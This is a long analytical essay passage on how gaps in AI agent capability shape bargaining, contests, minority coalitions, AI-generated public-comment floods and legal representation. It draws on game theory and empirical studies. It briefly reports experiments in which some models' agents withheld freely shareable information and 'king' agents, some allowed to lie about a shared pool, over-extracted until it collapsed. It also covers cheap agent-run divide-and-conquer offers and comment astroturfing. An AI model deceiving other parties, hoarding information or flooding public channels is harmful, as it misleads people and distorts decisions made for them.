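Whether competition between buyers helps the seller can depend on how the parties communicate. Suppose the seller of the $20 item has two possible buyers, who value it at $30 and $26. In one model that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe, the seller announces a price to both buyers and both can reply with offers. The price comes out at about $26, because the seller can play the buyers off against each other. In another model, the seller telephones one buyer at a time and can switch buyers only when it is the seller's turn to make an offer. The price is then about $25, the same as it would be with the $30 buyer alone.

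This suggests one way a seller could profit from running many agents. If the agents talk to all the buyers at once, the sale is more like an auction than like phoning buyers one at a time, so the seller might gain more from competition among the buyers without haggling any better.

*Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) found that the cap is less secure when the alternative is itself the result of bargaining. In its model, the seller chooses which of the two buyers to approach in each round. The usual prediction, as the parties become very patient, is a price of $26 here. That prediction holds if nobody's behaviour depends on what happened in earlier rounds, but without that restriction, any price from $25 to $30 is possible.

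The price can fall below $26 if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a failed round, because the buyers then hardly compete. It can rise towards $30 if the keener buyer expects that refusing would send the seller into a long, fruitless negotiation with the other buyer. Abreu and Manea rule out both cases with conditions they find plausible but don't insist on. A capable agent might be good at creating whichever expectation suits its principal, but their model can't be used to test this because it assumes that everyone reasons equally well.

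### Players of unequal reasoning power

When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, the stronger one might learn to predict the weaker. Game theorists have studied this using finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's next move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. A machine with more states can follow longer patterns and keep track of more of what has happened.

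The simplest test is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a dollar if the coins match while the other wins it if they differ. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average against anyone, but a predictable player can lose every round.

*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath 1991; journal version 1993) examines how much larger one machine must be to exploit another in games like this, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the smaller machine has *n* states, the larger machine's advantage shrinks to nothing as *n* grows unless its size grows exponentially with *n*, so even *n*¹⁰⁰ states aren't enough.

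Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the size at which the larger machine can predict nearly every move. In matching pennies, it needs about 2ⁿ states against a machine with n states. That is roughly 1,000 states against a machine with 10, and 10³⁰ against a machine with 100, though these figures only convey the scale because the theorem is about very large machines. A machine with about 1.999ⁿ states still wins almost every round, so the advantage doesn't vanish suddenly below 2ⁿ.

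The small machine protects itself by choosing a random sequence of *n* heads and tails, keeping it secret and playing it repeatedly. For any one state that the large machine might be in, the chance that it does well against the sequence falls exponentially as *n* grows. More states give the large machine more chances to do well, but even *n*¹⁰⁰ states are too few to offset that fall when *n* is large. A machine with exponentially many states can identify its opponent and then play a reply prepared for it.

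This result gives limited reassurance to people with modest agents, because the small machine is safe only if it starts with the rules, the payoffs and the right probability for each move. Ben-Porath counted the states needed to carry out a strategy and deliberately left out the work of choosing one. A stronger AI model probably has its biggest advantage in choosing a strategy, since a tenant's agent isn't given the right probability for each counteroffer.

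Secrecy is also harder for AI agents. If a tenant uses a popular open-weight model, the landlord can download it and bargain with it thousands of times before making a real offer. Its answers would vary, but habits such as always conceding in the third round would show up.

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) considered games between a finite automaton and an opponent with no limits. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the opponent can hold the automaton to the payoff it can guarantee itself, which in matching pennies means losing every round. But in some other games the weaker player can come out ahead, which the paper's subtitle calls "The Tyranny of the Weak".

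Suppose two agents have to divide $10 every day and get nothing on any day when they disagree. One is a crude program that always demands $8. The other is brilliant, and after trying refusal, argument and punishment, it learns that nothing changes the program's demand. Its best reply is then to take $2 a day. Two brilliant agents might have settled on $5 each. The brilliant agent gets $3 a day less than that because it can adapt to a program that can't.

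### Whether a simple agent could hold firm

Schelling had described this kind of advantage three decades earlier. He argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he wouldn't do it. A seller who knows about the bet and would rather have $16,000 than keep the house has to accept that price, even if the seller is cleverer or richer than the buyer.

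Schelling also noted that a principal can bind itself through an agent by giving the agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change and letting the other side see them. A simple program seems ideal for this. A tenant could publish ten lines of code that accept any rent up to $1,400 and refuse anything higher. The landlord's agent could read the code and see that no argument would get a higher rent.

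But the landlord may not believe that the tenant will leave the program alone. If the landlord refuses, the tenant can replace the program with one that has a limit of $1,500. The landlord can also skip the program and telephone the tenant. Schelling saw the same weakness in the buyer's bet, since the seller might find the third party and pay for the buyer's release. For the limit to be credible, an outside body would have to lock the program's instructions and prove to the landlord that it had done so.

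Most personal agents are also more complex than a ten-line program. An agent that understands ordinary language may be open to persuasion, and Schelling observed that a bargainer can undo the other party's commitment by showing them that it doesn't really apply. The landlord's agent might suggest that $1,450 with free parking is within the spirit of the limit. A rigid program would refuse this offer, but it would do so even if the parking were worth $100 to the tenant.

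Richer people can use simple programs too. A landlord can run a ten-line program that rejects any rent under $1,600. If the landlord commits first, the tenant has to pay at least that much or give up the apartment. If both commit at the same time to incompatible rents, there is no deal, which is usually worse for the tenant, who needs a home.

Landlords may also have better ways to commit to a position. Schelling thought the advantage went to a party that could point to many other negotiations in which a concession would count against it. The owner of 500 flats can plausibly refuse a discount because the other tenants would hear about it, while a tenant with one lease can't give a similar reason for holding firm.

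Forfeits might favour the tenant instead. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models commitment as a cost of backing down, which is more realistic than treating it as unbreakable. A $500 penalty for exceeding a limit would deter a person with little money far more than a millionaire, so the poorer party's promise could be more believable, though that party would need to have $500 to put at risk.

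### Contests

Bargaining limits what a stronger agent can take because the weaker party can refuse any terms worse than its outside option. Contests have no such limit. When two firms compete for one government contract, the loser gets nothing and has still paid for its bid.

Economists often describe a contest with a formula named after Gordon Tullock. If one side puts in effort *x* and the other puts in *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

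*x*ʳ/(*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ),

where *r* measures how strongly effort decides the result. When *r* is 0, the contest is a coin toss. Suppose one side puts in three times as much effort as the other. It wins 63% of the time if *r* is 0.5, 75% if *r* is 1, 90% if *r* is 2 and 99.6% if *r* is 5. In a race between fast traders, *r* is so high that a tiny lead takes everything.

In a contest, each side's chance of winning depends only on its effort relative to the other's. If both sides buy agents that do ten times as much, their chances stay the same, though both may have paid more. An agent good enough to get fair terms from a shop may therefore still have almost no chance in a contest against a much stronger agent.

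Effort also costs money, so the weaker side has to decide how hard to try. Suppose the prize is worth $10,000 and *r* is 1. If both sides pay the same price for effort, each will spend $2,500, because beyond that another dollar adds less than a dollar to its expected winnings. Each wins half the time and gains $2,500 on average after costs. Now suppose the first side's agents do three times as much work per dollar. Both sides cut their spending to $1,875, but the first side wins 75% of the time.

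| | Chance of winning | Spending | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side, equal agents | 50% | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Side with the better agents | 75% | $1,875 | $5,625 |
| Side with the worse agents | 25% | $1,875 | $625 |

The weaker side's expected gain falls by three quarters. In the bargain over the $20 item, the buyer lost only half of their gain when the seller's share rose from half to three quarters, and another seller's offer reduced that loss further.

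Because returns to spending on agents diminish, spending ten times as much buys less than ten times the useful effort. The size of the lead and *r* both depend on the task. Luck plays a much larger part in applying for a grant than in reserving the last seat on a flight.

### Where a capability gap matters most and least

A capable agent can gain by discovering the other side's private information or concealing its own. Suppose the seller of the $20 item can make one final offer, and knows only that half of all buyers would pay up to $30 and the other half up to $26. Asking $30 earns $10 half the time, or $5 on average. Asking $26 earns $6 every time, so the seller asks $26 and the keener buyers keep $4 each. An agent that could tell the buyers apart, perhaps from how quickly they reply, would charge each one the maximum and earn $8 on average. The extra $2 would come entirely from the keener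 buyers, who would lose their $4 because their agents revealed that they would pay more.

Hidden information can matter more when it concerns a bargainer's cost of waiting. In Rubinstein's model with a fixed cost for each round of delay, the first proposer gets the whole surplus if it knows its opponent's cost is higher than its own, but almost nothing if it knows the opponent's cost is lower. An opponent with a higher cost therefore has a strong incentive to act as if its cost were lower, and a good agent should be better both at bluffing this way and at detecting the bluff.

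A deal with many issues also leaves more room for skill, since an agent can gain by linking them. Schelling gives an example with two projects, each of which costs 3 to carry out and is worth 2 to one neighbour and 4 to the other. The first neighbour would not pay for either project alone, so the second pays for both and gains 2, while the first gains 4 without paying. But the second neighbour can offer to do one project on condition that the first does the other. The first then pays 3 for benefits worth 4 and gains 1, while the second gains 5. An agent that spots this link for the second neighbour shifts 3 units to it from the first, who may still think the arrangement perfectly fair.

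The gap matters more when the weaker party has few alternatives, as in a divorce, a dispute with an insurer or a job search in a town with one large employer. It matters most when the prize can't be divided and the loser gets nothing.

Posted prices leave very little for a better agent to win. A supermarket charges every customer the same price for milk, so an agent can only choose a different shop. This protection would disappear if shops set a separate price for each customer's agent. Competition among many sellers has a similar effect even where people haggle, because any agent that can find a second and third offer can refuse to pay more than the best of them.

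Competition protects only the side that has plenty of alternatives. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a market in which buyers and sellers meet at random, bargain in pairs and leave once they have traded. If nobody new arrives and finding a partner takes almost no time or money, the scarcer side takes the entire surplus. With 60 tenants looking for 40 identical flats, the landlords would get all of it, and even a very clever agent couldn't bargain a tenant's rent down. But the tenants would also compete with one another, and those with slower or weaker agents would be more likely to be among the 20 left without a flat.

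## How a well-equipped minority could out-organise a divided majority

A rich person with a good agent can gain in private deals without allies, but usually needs them to change or block a law. Madison thought a minority would fail at this because the majority could outvote it. In 1896, the Italian political scientist Gaetano Mosca argued instead that a hundred people acting together would beat a thousand who had no agreement among themselves, because the hundred could deal with the thousand "one by one".

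Mosca added that a minority reaches an understanding more easily because it is small. The economist Mancur Olson gave the usual explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a small group, each member's share of a common gain can be large enough to be worth working for, while in a large group each member gains little and can leave the work to others.

If everyone had a good agent, large groups might lose much of this handicap, as Krier hopes. The case is harder after the auction among the hundred people, when the 20 rich have all the good agents and the 80 poor have weak ones. The rich are still split between north and south and still need 31 poor allies to win a vote.

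### Finding a common interest and settling disputes

The rich first have to find something they all want. People are often reluctant to tell a possible rival what they would accept, so this can take a human go-between weeks of private conversations. Twenty agents could compare their principals' views on hundreds of questions in minutes and reveal only those on which everyone agrees.

Searching widely matters because full agreement is rare. Suppose that on each question, each of 20 rich people has an 80% chance of taking the view most common among the rich. If their views are independent, the chance that all 20 take it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But an agent that checks 200 questions would find, on average, two or three on which all 20 agree. One might be a property tax change that would save each person $10,000 a year.

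A quarrel over the railway could still break up the alliance. Suppose a northern route is worth $6,000 to each of the 10 rich northerners, and a southern route is worth $4,000 to each of the 10 rich southerners. If the two groups compete and each is equally likely to win, a northerner can expect $3,000 and a southerner $2,000. Their agents could instead agree that everyone will back the northern route and that each northerner will pay one southerner $2,500, which economists call a side payment. Each northerner then gains $3,500 and each southerner $2,500. Both are $500 better off than they could expect to be if they competed, and they can still work together on the tax.

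The 80 poor people disagree about the same railway and could in principle strike the same bargain. But 40 of them would have to pay and the other 40 would have to agree to accept, and they have less cash and only weak agents to arrange the deal. The rich could therefore use payments to settle a disagreement that still divides everyone else.

Side payments work well for disputes about money. A rich Catholic and a rich atheist who disagree about abortion won't resolve it with a $2,500 payment, though they may agree to set the issue aside. Each side also has to trust the other to keep the bargain after the payment is made.

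### Approaching outsiders one at a time

The organised minority then has to win over some outsiders, or at least keep them from uniting. Economic research on exclusive contracts has examined how cheaply this can be done. In 1991, Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley argued that a seller could keep a rival out of the market by getting customers to promise not to buy from the rival. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected and extended their argument in 2000.

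Suppose there are three customers, and the rival needs at least two of them to cover its costs. Two signatures are enough to shut it out. Each customer then loses 9 through higher prices, whether or not they signed. The seller gains 21 and the customers lose 27 in total, so the contracts leave the seller and customers together 6 worse off.

The seller can publicly offer two customers slightly more than 9 each. Both will sign because the payment exceeds their loss. The seller spends just over 18 and keeps just under 3, while the third customer loses 9 with no compensation. This is a divide-and-conquer offer, which wins over some members of a group cheaply because the members cannot commit to acting together.

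Approaching the customers in sequence is far cheaper. If the first customer refuses, the seller needs both of the others and can get them for 9 each. The total of 18 is still less than 21, so the seller would go ahead and the first customer would lose 9 anyway. A first customer who works this out will sign for almost nothing. The second will too, since the seller could answer a refusal by buying the third signature for 9. The seller therefore keeps nearly all of the 21. This works only if the seller could afford the payments of 9, even though it never has to make them.

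If the seller stood to gain only 15, it couldn't afford to pay 18 after a refusal. The first customer could then hold out for 9, because refusing would save everybody. The second would still sign for almost nothing, and the seller would keep 6. A seller who stood to gain less than 9 would have to give up.

The same arithmetic applies to a landlord who wants to stop a tenants' association that needs at least two of the three tenants to survive. The landlord could approach three people by telephone, but with 10,000 residents, somebody has to choose the order, tailor each offer, keep track of the answers and adjust the next offer. If each approach takes an hour of staff time at $30, approaching everyone costs $300,000. If an agent can do it for 50 cents, the total is $5,000, and plans that used to be too small to justify the expense become profitable.

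People don't give in quite as easily as the theory predicts. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) found that sellers who approached buyers in sequence shut out the rival significantly more often than sellers who made all their offers at once. But the sequential sellers paid buyers a substantial amount to sign, rather than almost nothing.

Human organisers may also fail to press their advantage because the reasoning is hard. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) argues that when negotiators need to build a majority but can't easily tell which players are weak, they make fairly equal offers, even where theory predicts that one party could dictate the result. A capable agent could do the calculation in seconds and might offer less. But people may still refuse its offers out of pride or because they haven't followed the logic.

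The strategy also depends on whether people can see one another's offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, showed that divide-and-conquer offers fail if they are private and buyers make certain cautious assumptions about what others were offered. For example, a buyer who gets a surprising offer might assume that nobody else's offer has changed. An organiser whose agents make thousands of private offers would probably need a way to prove to each person what the others had accepted.

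In *Naked Exclusion*, their reply to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) themselves maintained that exclusionary contracts normally cost too much and are profitable only under limited conditions. One condition is that the rival needs a certain scale to operate. If it could survive on a single customer, the seller would need all three customers to sign. Each could then save the rival by refusing, so the signatures would cost 27, more than the seller gains.

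Groups are more vulnerable when they need many people to act together. An opponent can defeat a boycott or a rent strike by getting some participants to drop out. But a lawsuit against a polluting factory may need only one determined resident, so the factory's owner would have to buy out every resident who might bring it.

Customers who could bind themselves to act together would defeat the seller, because they would refuse any total payment below 27. They would be willing to spend up to 27 between them on a way to bind themselves. All three would have to take part, because two acting as a pair would accept 18, and the seller would pay it and leave the third with the loss.

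### Filling public channels

Governments often ask for public comments before they make a rule. An organised minority can use these consultations to look like a majority, and Sharp and colleagues say that well-resourced people could use swarms of agents to overwhelm them.

A 2025 campaign in California came close to this. In June, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns.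 Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the local gas utility, and he didn't answer questions about who had paid.

Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the agency contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Of the five who replied, two had sent the comments and three knew nothing about them. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reported that state lawmakers asked for an investigation in March 2026.

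Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the comments were false. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, although the firm offers AI tools for personalising messages. The firm had earlier said it contacted more than half a million people from its database. The comments may not have decided the vote. Klink pointed out that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty in court. The case is good evidence that a paid campaign can fill a channel that few ordinary people use, but weaker evidence about what AI adds.

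A British consultation on smoking and vaping in October 2023 shows how crude automation can be. The health department judged that bots had sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Those responses contained only ticked boxes. All but two answered the same three questions, and over 99.9% of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans, according to a newspaper report quoted in Black's *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (2026). Support would have been below a fifth if the department had counted every response, but it excluded the suspect ones and the ban went ahead.

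Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who documented the episode, couldn't check the department's method or find out who was responsible. A simple program could tick three boxes without AI, though newspapers called the senders AI bots. The responses were also easy to spot because they were so crude. If an AI agent wrote 90,000 different letters, each with its own anecdote and a few spelling mistakes, they would be much harder to filter out.

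Ordinary people can flood these channels as well. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), summarising a Guardian report, quotes a Labour Party caseworker who says a trickle of AI-assisted messages in 2024 has become an avalanche. About half of the emails the caseworker's office receives now involve AI. Researchers call the problem "agentic flooding". A free chatbot can write a good enough complaint, so the capability gap matters little here. The rich can send more messages, but volume counts for less as officials stop treating a full inbox as a sign of public feeling.

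Which side benefits depends largely on how officials respond. The Californian agency is considering a secure portal for comments. A portal that verified each person's identity would favour the majority, because a rich person would count only once. If officials instead gave up on written comments and listened to people they already knew, they would favour whoever could afford a lobbyist.

### Whether stronger agents coordinate better

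All of this assumes that the agents of 20 rich people can work together. Experiments on whether stronger models do this better have given conflicting results.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used 32 puzzles that a single agent could usually solve when it had all the information. They then split the information evenly between two copies of the same model, which exchanged messages until one proposed an answer. Across 11 models, the resulting drop in score, which they called the collaboration tax, shrank steadily as capability rose. The weakest models lost about half of their score, and even the best lost some.

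The pairs that failed often stated facts that neither agent had been given. They also neglected to ask each other for missing facts, combine their two halves or check the proposed answer. Sun and colleagues added about a sentence of instruction for each of these four faults and recovered a substantial part of the loss. Anyone with a weak agent could paste in the same instructions for free.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found almost no relation between capability and cooperation. In its game, ten agents running on the same model each hold some of 100 pieces of information and need other agents' pieces to complete their tasks. Agents lose nothing by passing on a piece, and every agent is told to maximise the group's revenue. Groups running on OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect cooperation would allow, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%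 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%. Across eight models, the correlation between cooperation and general capability was 0.16, though eight models are too few to be conclusive.

To find out why o3 did so badly, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, groups of o3 agents reached 95%, so they could ask for information and use it. When software made the requests and the agents only had to answer, they reached 15%, because they withheld information they could have shared at no loss to themselves. A small bonus for sharing largely fixed this problem in the models that had it.

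In the puzzles, neither agent can succeed without the other, whereas in the game, an agent gains nothing by helping. An alliance to cut a tax that all its members pay resembles the puzzles, so stronger agents should do well. When northern members need help with something that benefits only the north, the alliance is more like the game, and the side payments serve the same purpose as the bonus.

Other tests suggest that coordination is still difficult for most models. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), language-model agents averaged only about 6% of the total score at every level of difficulty, and larger open-weight models weren't consistently better than smaller ones. *MECoBench* (2026), which puts agents in simulated physical environments, found that the overhead of coordination hurt weaker models' performance more. But three 8-billion-parameter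 agents that could communicate performed nearly as well as a single 32-billion-parameter agent. This is mildly encouraging for a majority with cheap agents, because it shows that numbers can make up for part of a gap in quality.

The agents in these experiments all had a common task. If 20 rich people formed an alliance through their agents, each agent would serve a different person, who might want to pay a little less than a fair share. The experiments don't test whether an alliance would survive those competing interests.

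### Cooperation when one agent has more power

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can take up to $30 a round, and whatever remains then doubles, up to the original $120. If the four take $60 in total in a round, the pool refills completely, so it can last the whole game. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses for good.

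Borah compared a group of equals with three unequal groups. In the first, a "boss" has the same $30 limit as the others but chooses last, after seeing what they took. In the second, a "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the third, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool. If the three ordinary agents take $15 each, $75 remains. A king who then takes $15 keeps the pool full, while one who takes $66 leaves $9 and destroys it.

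Cooperation fell as power became more unequal. Across 11 models, the share of games in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was on average 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every game among equals or with a boss, but in none with a king. GPT-4o-mini's pools collapsed within two rounds when there was a king, even though it answered every test question about sustainable amounts correctly.

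All four agents in a game ran on the same model, so the king's power came from the rules rather than from greater ability. The ordinary agents also could not talk to one another, punish the king or form a coalition, all of which agents might do for a majority in real life. The results are therefore closer to a warning about positions of power than a test of unequal agents.

The games also count against the idea that domination benefits the dominant party. A king that empties the pool in the first round has nothing to take in the other 11. In the GPT-4o and o3 games that lasted to the end, the king took very little until the final round, then took a large share. An organised minority with patient agents might do the same, giving the majority little to complain about until it was too late.

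### How far the rich agree

Cross-cutting interests divide the rich as they divide everyone else. To see how much they still agree on, Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was about $7.5 million, for *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013). The interviewees were much more conservative on economic questions than the general public. Only 17% wanted the government to redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the public. About 35% thought the government should spend whatever was necessary to give all children really good public schools, compared with 87% of the public.

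The American technology elite has different views. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). Most supported redistribution, including higher taxes on people like themselves, and were liberal on social questions. But they opposed government regulation of business, especially of how companies hire and fire workers.

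Both samples are narrow, since one covers a single city and the other a single industry, and some of the founders weren't especially rich. Together, the samples suggest that taxes would split a coalition of the rich and that opposition to regulation might unite it.

People who made their money in the same industry can disagree even about how to regulate it. In the 2026 US midterm campaign, two groups with money from the AI industry worked against each other. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. In a New York congressional primary, Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's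 AI safety law, while a group allied with Public First Action spent money supporting him.

These donors have access to the best AI agents in the world, but they didn't use them to settle their differences and form a bloc. That fits Dahl's picture of divided leaders who counter one another's persuasion. However, they disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI developers, and neither group was formed to stop rich people from having better agents than poor people.

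### Votes and binding agreements among the majority

Elections protect the majority from divide-and-conquer offers better than exclusive contracts protect customers. A rich organiser who pays for a vote can't check how the person voted, because the ballot is secret, whereas a seller can check whether a customer has signed. Paying for votes is also a crime in most democracies. Such offers therefore work better on leases, petitions and public comments than on votes. An organiser can still try to persuade voters, but voters can listen to both sides without giving anything up.

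Many decisions never reach voters, though. The Californian heater rules were defeated in a vote of 12 people. A well-equipped minority would do best to concentrate on boards, regulators and private contracts, where it needs to win over only a few people or can deal with many people separately.

Agents could also help the majority bind itself. Suppose each of the three customers deposits 8 with an outside body and will lose the deposit on signing the seller's contract. If the first customer refuses, the seller now has to pay each of the others 17, to cover both the deposit and the loss of 9. That makes 34, which is more than the 21 the seller would gain, so the seller cannot credibly threaten to carry on without the first customer. The first customer can therefore hold out for 17. The second would then sign for 8, because the seller could still afford to pay the third 17 instead. The total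 of 25 is still more than the seller would gain, so the seller's plan fails and all three customers get their deposits back.

An agreement of this kind can work without brilliant agents if there is a standard contract, a trustworthy body to hold the deposits and software that can collect many signatures at once. One good agent could write the contract for all 80 poor people, so the majority doesn't need as many good agents as the rich have. A single wealthy ally could pay for the arrangement, and such allies are likely because some of the group's divisions cut across wealth.

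Timing is a bigger difficulty. The customers have to reach their agreement before the seller makes its offers, and a well-equipped seller might finish making them in an afternoon. People who struggle to pay the rent may also be unable to spare a deposit. In some cases, the law forbids such agreements. American competition law, for instance, can treat independent contractors who agree on a minimum fee as a price-fixing conspiracy.

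### Better agents as an interest the rich share

Having much better agents than everyone else would give the rich a new shared interest, which the argument from cross-cutting interests leaves out. A rich northerner and a rich southerner may disagree about the railway, taxes and religion, but both gain at the expense of their tenants, employees and customers because their agents are better. Suppose each of the 20 rich people gains $5,000 a year this way, at the expense of the other 80. If the government proposed to give everyone an equally good agent, each of the 20 would stand to lose $5,000 a year, while each of the 80 would stand to gain $1,250. The rich, who also have the better agents, would therefore share an interest in opposing the proposal, whichever region they live in. By Olson's reasoning, each of them would also have four times as much reason to get involved as each of the 80.

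The rich wouldn't need to conspire, or even think they were doing anything wrong. They could argue that people should be free to buy whatever software they like. Madison expected people with an unjust purpose to distrust one another, but most people see nothing unjust in paying for a better service. The technology founders' dislike of regulation suggests that many of them would find this argument appealing even if they supported higher taxes.

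Blocking a measure is also easier than passing one. The alliance wouldn't need 31 poor allies if it could win over one committee or delay a bill until the session ended. Even in Dahl's account of New Haven, the downtown business community could often block measures.

But the minority's interest is less uniform than in the example. The companies that sell agents make more money by selling them to everybody, and their owners are among the richest people. Meta already gives Muse away. These companies would probably fight a limit on how much agent capability a rich customer could buy, but they might welcome a public scheme that paid for good agents for the poor, since they would supply them. Many employers would also like their workers to have better agents at work.

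A rich person's most valuable negotiations may also be with other rich people, since the other side in a company sale or an inheritance dispute is usually rich too. Each side wants the better agent, and a rule that gave everyone equal agents would help whichever side had the weaker one.

Finally, people defend an advantage only if they know they have it. Participants in Project Deal couldn't reliably tell when a stronger model had represented them. A landlord whose agent gets an extra 2% on every lease may put it down to a strong market, and may not notice a bill that would take that advantage away. But if the agent has instructions to watch for laws that could affect the landlord's income, it would flag the bill, and other landlords' agents with the same instructions would flag it the same day.

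## What unequal human representatives have achieved for the rich

Landlords already have lobbyists and trade associations to watch for bills that threaten their income. Rich people and large companies also hire better lawyers, tax advisers and traders than most people can afford. How much these representatives win for their clients gives a rough idea of what a better AI agent might be worth. Researchers have found large gains in some courts and markets and almost none in others.

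### Repeat players in court

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter published "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead", an essay on who benefits from the courts. He divided litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who go often. A tenant facing eviction is a one-shotter, while the owner of 500 flats is a repeat player. In *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer call Galanter's essay perhaps the most influential article in its field.

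Galanter saw that repeat players have other advantages besides better lawyers. They write the contract before any dispute begins, get to know the court's staff and spread the cost of a specialist over many cases. They can also "play for rules", or try to get rulings that will help them in later cases. If an insurer has rejected 1,000 similar claims of $2,000 each, no claimant would sensibly spend more than $2,000 on a lawyer. But a ruling for one claimant could cost the insurer $2 million if the others relied on it, so the insurer can justify hiring a very good lawyer. It could also pay the claimant with the strongest case $10,000 to drop it before a judge decides.

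Repeat players aren't always rich, but *‘To Have and Have Not’*, a study of historical civil court records, found that they tended to be wealthier. *A Classic at 25*, a later assessment of Galanter's essay, argues that doing well in court has fairly little to do with why the haves do so well in life. That seems right for landlords, who get most of their income from tenants who pay the rent without being sued.

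### Randomised trials of legal help

Comparing people who have lawyers with people who don't can mislead, because lawyers may pick the stronger cases and determined people look harder for a lawyer. James Greiner of Harvard Law School and his colleagues avoided this problem by using a lottery to decide which applicants for free legal help got a lawyer.

*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) compares two of these trials, both on evictions in Massachusetts. In both, tenants and former homeowners first attended a session on how evictions work, and those whose landlords had already sued got help with the court forms. The lottery then determined which participants were offered a lawyer for the whole case. In the District Court trial, 96% of those not offered one got no further legal help. In the Housing Court trial, those not offered one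 could use a "lawyer for the day", who helped them negotiate on the day of a hearing but didn't speak for them before the judge.

| | District Court, offered a full lawyer | District Court, not offered one | Housing Court, offered a full lawyer | Housing Court, referred to a lawyer for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 76 | 53 | 85 | 99 |
| Lost their home | 34% | 62% | 67% | 66% |
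| Average months of rent saved | 9.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Average motions before judgment | 1.4 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

In the District Court, the offer of a lawyer nearly halved the share of people who lost their homes. People offered a lawyer also saved much more money on average, but the amounts varied so widely that a few very large savings probably account for much of that average. In the Housing Court, people offered full representation received about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with an estimated 1.7 hours for the others, but the offer made no clear difference. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect.

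The two trials differed in several ways. The legal aid office in the District Court trial chose cases in which it thought a lawyer could change the result, while the office in the Housing Court trial took almost anyone who was eligible. About 90% of landlords in the District Court had lawyers, compared with roughly 60% in the Housing Court, so a tenant without one was at a greater disadvantage in the District Court.

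The Housing Court also left lawyers less to do. Almost nothing reached the judge until a court employee had held a mediation session, where the employee could suggest terms and predict the judge's ruling. Only seven of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence. Housing Court lawyers avoided confrontation, while District Court lawyers filed many more motions, formal requests to the judge that can put pressure on the other side.

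Greiner and colleagues consider two explanations for the Housing Court trial's result: a little legal help may be nearly as good as a lot, or neither may have achieved much there. A comparison with the District Court suggests the second. People in the Housing Court who had a lawyer for the day, or could have had one, lost their homes about as often as people in the District Court who had almost no help. But Greiner and colleagues warn that any comparison between the two courts is speculative, since the lottery didn't decide which court people went to.

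In 1972 Vaughan Stapleton and Lee Teitelbaum reported on an experiment that offered lawyers to young people accused of offences in two cities. In one court, the offer cut the share found delinquent from 56% to 40%. In the other it had no discernible effect, apparently because the judges ran informal proceedings and discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

Lawyers can even do some harm. In Greiner and Pattanayak's *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), Harvard law students offered to represent people in appeals over unemployment benefits. About 76% of those who got an offer won, compared with 72% of those who didn't, a gap that chance could easily explain. But the offer delayed decisions by about two weeks, so some people entitled to benefits probably waited longer for them. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest that the hearings may already have been easy enough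 to handle without a lawyer, or that the people who sought help were unusually capable.

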